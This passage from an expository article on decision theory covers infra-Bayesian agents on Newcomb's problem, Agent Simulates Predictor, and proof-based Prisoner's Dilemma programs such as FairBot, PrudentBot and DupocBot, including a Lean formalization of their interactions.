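|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious agent did much better than a Bayesian agent whose starting beliefs were badly wrong. It did no better than one with correct beliefs, and much worse when most worlds were safe. A second kind of Bayesian agent, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, did almost as badly as the first when its starting beliefs were wrong, with a median regret of 595.2.

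Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff in dollars is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

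Raising the probability p of one-boxing from 0 to 1 changes the average payoff by 20α − 11 dollars, where α is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, switching from two boxes to one at an accuracy of 0.55.

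According to the paper's summary, the agent outperforms classical decision theories on Newcomb's problem, but the test included no causal or evidential agents. The comparison rests on the argument that a causal agent would take both boxes. The paper's payoffs imply that an evidential agent would switch to one-boxing at the same accuracy as the paper's agent, since 10α exceeds 10(1 − α) + 1 only when α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues accept that an evidential agent would one-box but say it would do so for the wrong reason.

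Worst-case planning also plays no role in the test. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has a single hypothesis, and the worst-case value is the ordinary average. It one-boxes because, in its model, the forecast depends on its policy. The researchers wrote that dependence into the model, so the agent did not have to infer it from the predictor's code or learn it from experience.

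## When the predictor or the other player also searches for proofs

The predictor in the original world program runs the agent's code. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, later known as *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent can work out exactly what the predictor will do. Slepnev presented it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011) as a case where agents with more computing power can do worse than agents with less.

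### A predictor with a smaller limit

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor, P(), searches for proofs of up to N symbols in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The agent reasons in PA, a weaker theory, but it has a provability oracle and so can use proofs of any length. With small changes of notation:

```
def U():
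    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return box_b
    return box_b + box_a

def P():
    go through all ZFC proofs of at most N symbols:
        if one proves "A()=1", return 1
        if one proves "A()=2", return 2
    return 2

def A():
    for u in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for a in [1, 2]:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                return a
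    return 2
```

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, for the following reasons:

1. P() performs a finite search, so PA can go through its run and prove what it returns.
2. Suppose P() returns 1. PA then proves that box B is full and that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. It does not prove that one-boxing pays that much, because it would then refute one-boxing, and the agent would one-box and make PA unsound. The agent therefore takes both boxes.
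3. Suppose P() returns 2. PA then proves that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, for the same reason as before, so the agent again takes both boxes.
4. ZFC can carry out this whole argument. The proof is short, because it has to write down the number N but does not have to go through the predictor's search. If N is large enough, P() finds the proof and returns 2.

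A one-line program that always returns 1 would get $1,000,000, since P() would quickly find a proof that it one-boxes.

Once the agent can prove what is in box B, it treats the contents as the same whichever action it considers, which is in effect the dominance argument. One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* argued that AIXI would fail on Newcomb's problem in a similar way, by working out whether the box is full and then taking both boxes.

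PA does not refute one-boxing, so the claim "one-boxing pays $0" is not a spurious conditional. In any model of PA where the agent one-boxes, the predictor has still proved that the agent two-boxes, so in that model ZFC has proved something false. PA cannot rule this out. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* allows that two-boxing may be right for an agent that does not know the predictor's theory is consistent, but still finds it worrying that PA proves a payoff of $0 for one-boxing but not $1,000,000, when it might have proved both or neither.

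The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap theories and search limits. Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The agent can no longer trace the predictor's search. But whatever PA proves about the agent is true, and PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its finite run, so ZFC proves that P() returns 1 exactly when A() does. The agent then derives that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and if ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of a higher payoff.

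| Agent's proofs | Predictor's proofs | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to N symbols | PA, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, up to N symbols | Two boxes | $1,000 |

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two results without any length limit. One side has an oracle for ZFC, and the other has a more powerful oracle for PA plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers have this property", where the property can be checked for each number. The agent's loss therefore occurs when the predictor has stronger axioms and the agent can deduce more from weaker ones, and is not a side effect of measuring proofs by length.

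### The dispute over fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asks whether this one is fair, since the predictor can be right only about algorithms simple enough for it. The problem is not extensional by the earlier definition, because two programs may both return 1 while P() finds a proof for only one of them. That program gets $1,000,000 and the other gets nothing.

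A participant in that discussion had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem fits none of them, and the participant thought it was unfair in spirit. However, the participant had not found a satisfactory class of fair problems for ordinary programs and invited others to look for one.

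Someone else imagined a long series of these problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor given the results of earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn any regular policy the agent followed, whatever the agent's code looked like. The outcome would then depend only on the policy, so the problem would be fair.

The predictor's stronger axioms drew a separate complaint under *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor knows that the agent's theory is consistent, but the agent does not know this about the predictor's theory. One cannot simply give the agent the missing knowledge, because two theories that prove each other consistent are both inconsistent. Call them S and T:

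1. If S were inconsistent, T could check the proof of the contradiction, so T would prove that S is inconsistent.
2. T also proves that S is consistent, so T would then be inconsistent too.
3. S can carry out these two steps, and S proves that T is consistent. S therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that T is inconsistent.

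These objections show that the problem is unusual, but they do not explain why the agent loses. It loses because it works out the prediction and then uses it. The predictor correctly forecasts that the agent will take both boxes. The problem also rewards any program that one-boxes and has a short enough proof of doing so, unlike the evil problems, which singled out one program.

A commenter asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The agent above could not act on that proof, because its code takes the first action with a suitable payoff claim. A better agent would have to choose one box without using what it could prove about the predictor, and would need a general way to recognise when to do that.

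### Naming numbers that sum to at most 10

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it is good at prediction, and writes 9 because they expect the agent to foresee this and respond with a 1.

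The agent works out that the human wrote 9, then works out its own payoff for each number it could write. It gets nothing for writing 0, $1 for writing 1, and nothing for any higher number, because the sum would exceed 10. It therefore writes 1, and the human gets $9.

Choosing a policy instead of an action does not help, because the agent learns the human's number by reasoning rather than observation. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first mover's advantage and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. They credit the game to Slepnev, but a commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* believes this is wrong and claims to have come up with it first. The commenter also defends Drescher's problem as fair because it captures something about real bargaining, which this game shows more directly.

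It is less clear here that the agent should have acted differently. If it always wrote 5, an opponent who could prove this would also write 5, and each would get $5. But the human in the example relies on UDT's reputation and would still write 9, so both would get nothing. Holding out helps the agent only if the other player's number depends on what the agent would do. In Drescher's problem, the forecast clearly depends on what the agent would do, because the predictor reaches it by a proof about the agent's code.

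### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

Two players who search for proofs about each other can also help each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and follows one rule:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    return D
```

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because PA is sound. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result isn't obvious, because each FairBot searches for a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code.

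Suppose two people have written FairBot differently. Let X be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and Y the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □X → Y and □Y → X.
2. If PA proves "X and Y", it also proves X and Y separately.
3. PA therefore proves that if "X and Y" has a proof, then X and Y are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "X and Y".

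Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't involve comparing their code, so the programs may be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, because both theories contain PA and the argument can be carried out in PA.

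The same theorem made an agent take $5 instead of $10. That agent used a proof about its own action to derive a vacuous conditional about the action it would not take. FairBot relies on a single unconditional sentence about the other player, which is true if PA proves it. Because FairBot doesn't consider what would happen if it acted differently, it doesn't use a conditional that the principle of explosion could make vacuously true.

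Löb's theorem can equally lead to mutual defection. By the same argument, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself. FairBot gets a good result because its programmer chose to make it cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

FairBot avoids worthless comparisons by not comparing payoffs at all, and this has a cost. With the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 3 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

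- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

The second condition excludes the program that always cooperates. This condition needs PA+1 because a FairBot defects against the constant defector only when it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can defect against it while it cooperates.

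### Searches of limited length

FairBot as written needs an oracle. A version that can run has to stop after checking proofs of up to k symbols. One might expect this version to defect against its copy, because each program can cooperate only after proving that the other does, and no proof of limited length could contain an endless chain of such steps.

The bounded form of Löb's theorem, which led Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the $5, shows that no such chain is necessary. If PA proves that a claim would be true if a proof of it were found within the limit, then the search finds such a proof when the limit is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) used the theorem to show that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if k is large enough. They call the program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

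The limit k on proof length does not block the argument, because a proof can describe a search without carrying it out. A PA proof that DupocBot would cooperate if it found a certain proof only needs to describe DupocBot's code and include the number k. The number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k, so a large limit leaves plenty of room for the rest of the argument.

Two DupocBots also form a *program equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. With the payoffs above, each gets 2. If one player switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, DupocBot defects too, and that player gets 1.

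"Large enough" still has no explicit value. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of a Löbian conclusion must be than the proof of its hypothesis. It also poses the problem of finding an explicit limit above which two copies cooperate in some particular proof system. Finding one would require proving that the system meets a condition of Critch's theorem and using a repaired version of the original cooperation argument.

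### The results checked in Lean

In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a computer-checked theory of such programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They used Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

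Earlier work had left the proof system partly unspecified, stating only what it should be able to do efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues define one completely:

- **Language.** The symbols of arithmetic, plus one constant for "cooperate" and one for "defect".
- **Axioms.** Those of PA, plus an axiom that one of the two constants is 0 and the other is 1, without settling which is which.
- **Length.** The number of symbols in a formal derivation.

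CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. The axioms treat the two actions alike, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This symmetry settled the question of what DupocBot does against CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open.

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the actions turns either sentence into the other.
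2. Both programs have the same limit, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the proof system is sound.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. Each program was looking for a true sentence, and neither sentence has a proof within the limit.

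The Lean proofs settle, at least for large k, 34 of the 36 possible pairings among the eight programs in the main collection, counting each program against itself. The two pairings that remain undecided both involve DupocBot. In one, its opponent is DBot, which simulates the other player against a program that always defects. DBot defects if the simulated player cooperates and cooperates otherwise.

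DupocBot defects against the constant defector because it can't prove the false claim that this program cooperates. DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that DBot cooperates, which requires proving that its own search against the constant defector fails. If the proof that DBot cooperates fits within k symbols, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and DBot still cooperates.

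A failed search is a finite fact, so the system can always prove it by checking every candidate. The open question is whether a proof exists that is no longer than the limit of the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can't always be so, using a program that looks for a proof that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise:

1. The search fails, since a program that found the proof would cooperate and make the system unsound. The program therefore defects.
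2. If the failure had a proof within the limit that led to "this program defects", the search would have found it.
3. The search would then have succeeded, which contradicts the first step.

The program follows a form of the chicken rule and is unpredictable for the same reason. DBot's case is less extreme and depends on how long a proof of bounded consistency must be. For every number n, the system proves that no derivation of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0, but nobody knows whether one with about n symbols exists. If DupocBot could find its proof against DBot within k symbols, the system could also prove, in about k symbols, that no derivation of about that length ends in a contradiction.

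PrudentBot solved the corresponding problem without length limits by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when there is a limit, one can only raise it, and the other player's search may then grow as well. When a calculation depends on whether the proof fits within the limit, they assume that it does not, then repeat the analysis assuming that it does.

### A predictor that must prove one-boxing

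These results apply to a Newcomb predictor that fills box B only if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the agent one-boxes. This predictor is DupocBot if filling the box and one-boxing count as cooperating, and leaving the box empty counts as defecting. The table gives the outcomes for large k, assuming that any agent that searches for proofs has the same limit as the predictor.

| Agent's rule | Choice | Box B | Payoff |
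|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both boxes | Two boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take one box only on proof that box B is full | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box unless there is proof that box B is empty | One box | Empty | $0 |
| Take one box unless the predictor would fill the box for a constant two-boxer | One box | Unknown | $1,000,000 or $0 |

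The predictor's proof system is sound, so it never fills the box for an agent that takes both, and no agent gets $1,001,000. But the predictor can leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes, so one-boxing is no longer enough to get the million. The predictor must also be able to prove, within its limit, that the agent one-boxes.

The third agent does this through the Löbian argument, and it never one-boxes with an empty box. The fourth agent is CupodBot facing DupocBot, and it always gets nothing, even though it seems more willing to take one box. Its search fails, so it one-boxes, but the predictor cannot prove that failure in time. The last agent, DBot, tests the predictor before trusting it. Whether DBot gets the million depends on the open question about bounded consistency.

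An agent that compares payoffs is harder to predict. The predictor can always prove the agent's choice by tracing the agent's run, if its limit on proof length allows. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that the obvious proof writes out the program's memory after every step. This can take about n² symbols for a run of n steps, or a trillion symbols for a million steps. A shorter proof for Slepnev's agent would have to use the argument that assumes PA is consistent, which requires axioms stronger than PA. The predictor would then have strong axioms and a small limit, as in Drescher's problem, and an agent able to reproduce the predictor's search would take both boxes.

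A time limit on the predictor can also defeat an agent designed to be predictable. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code for N steps and leaves the box empty if the code has not finished. Any proof about this world program has to include N. If N has no description shorter than its binary digits, the proof needs at least about log₂ N symbols, and there are about N binary strings of that length. An agent that tries every string will therefore run out of time before it finds the proof. It can succeed if N is enormous but easy to describe, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, because the proof can then be short enough to find within N steps.
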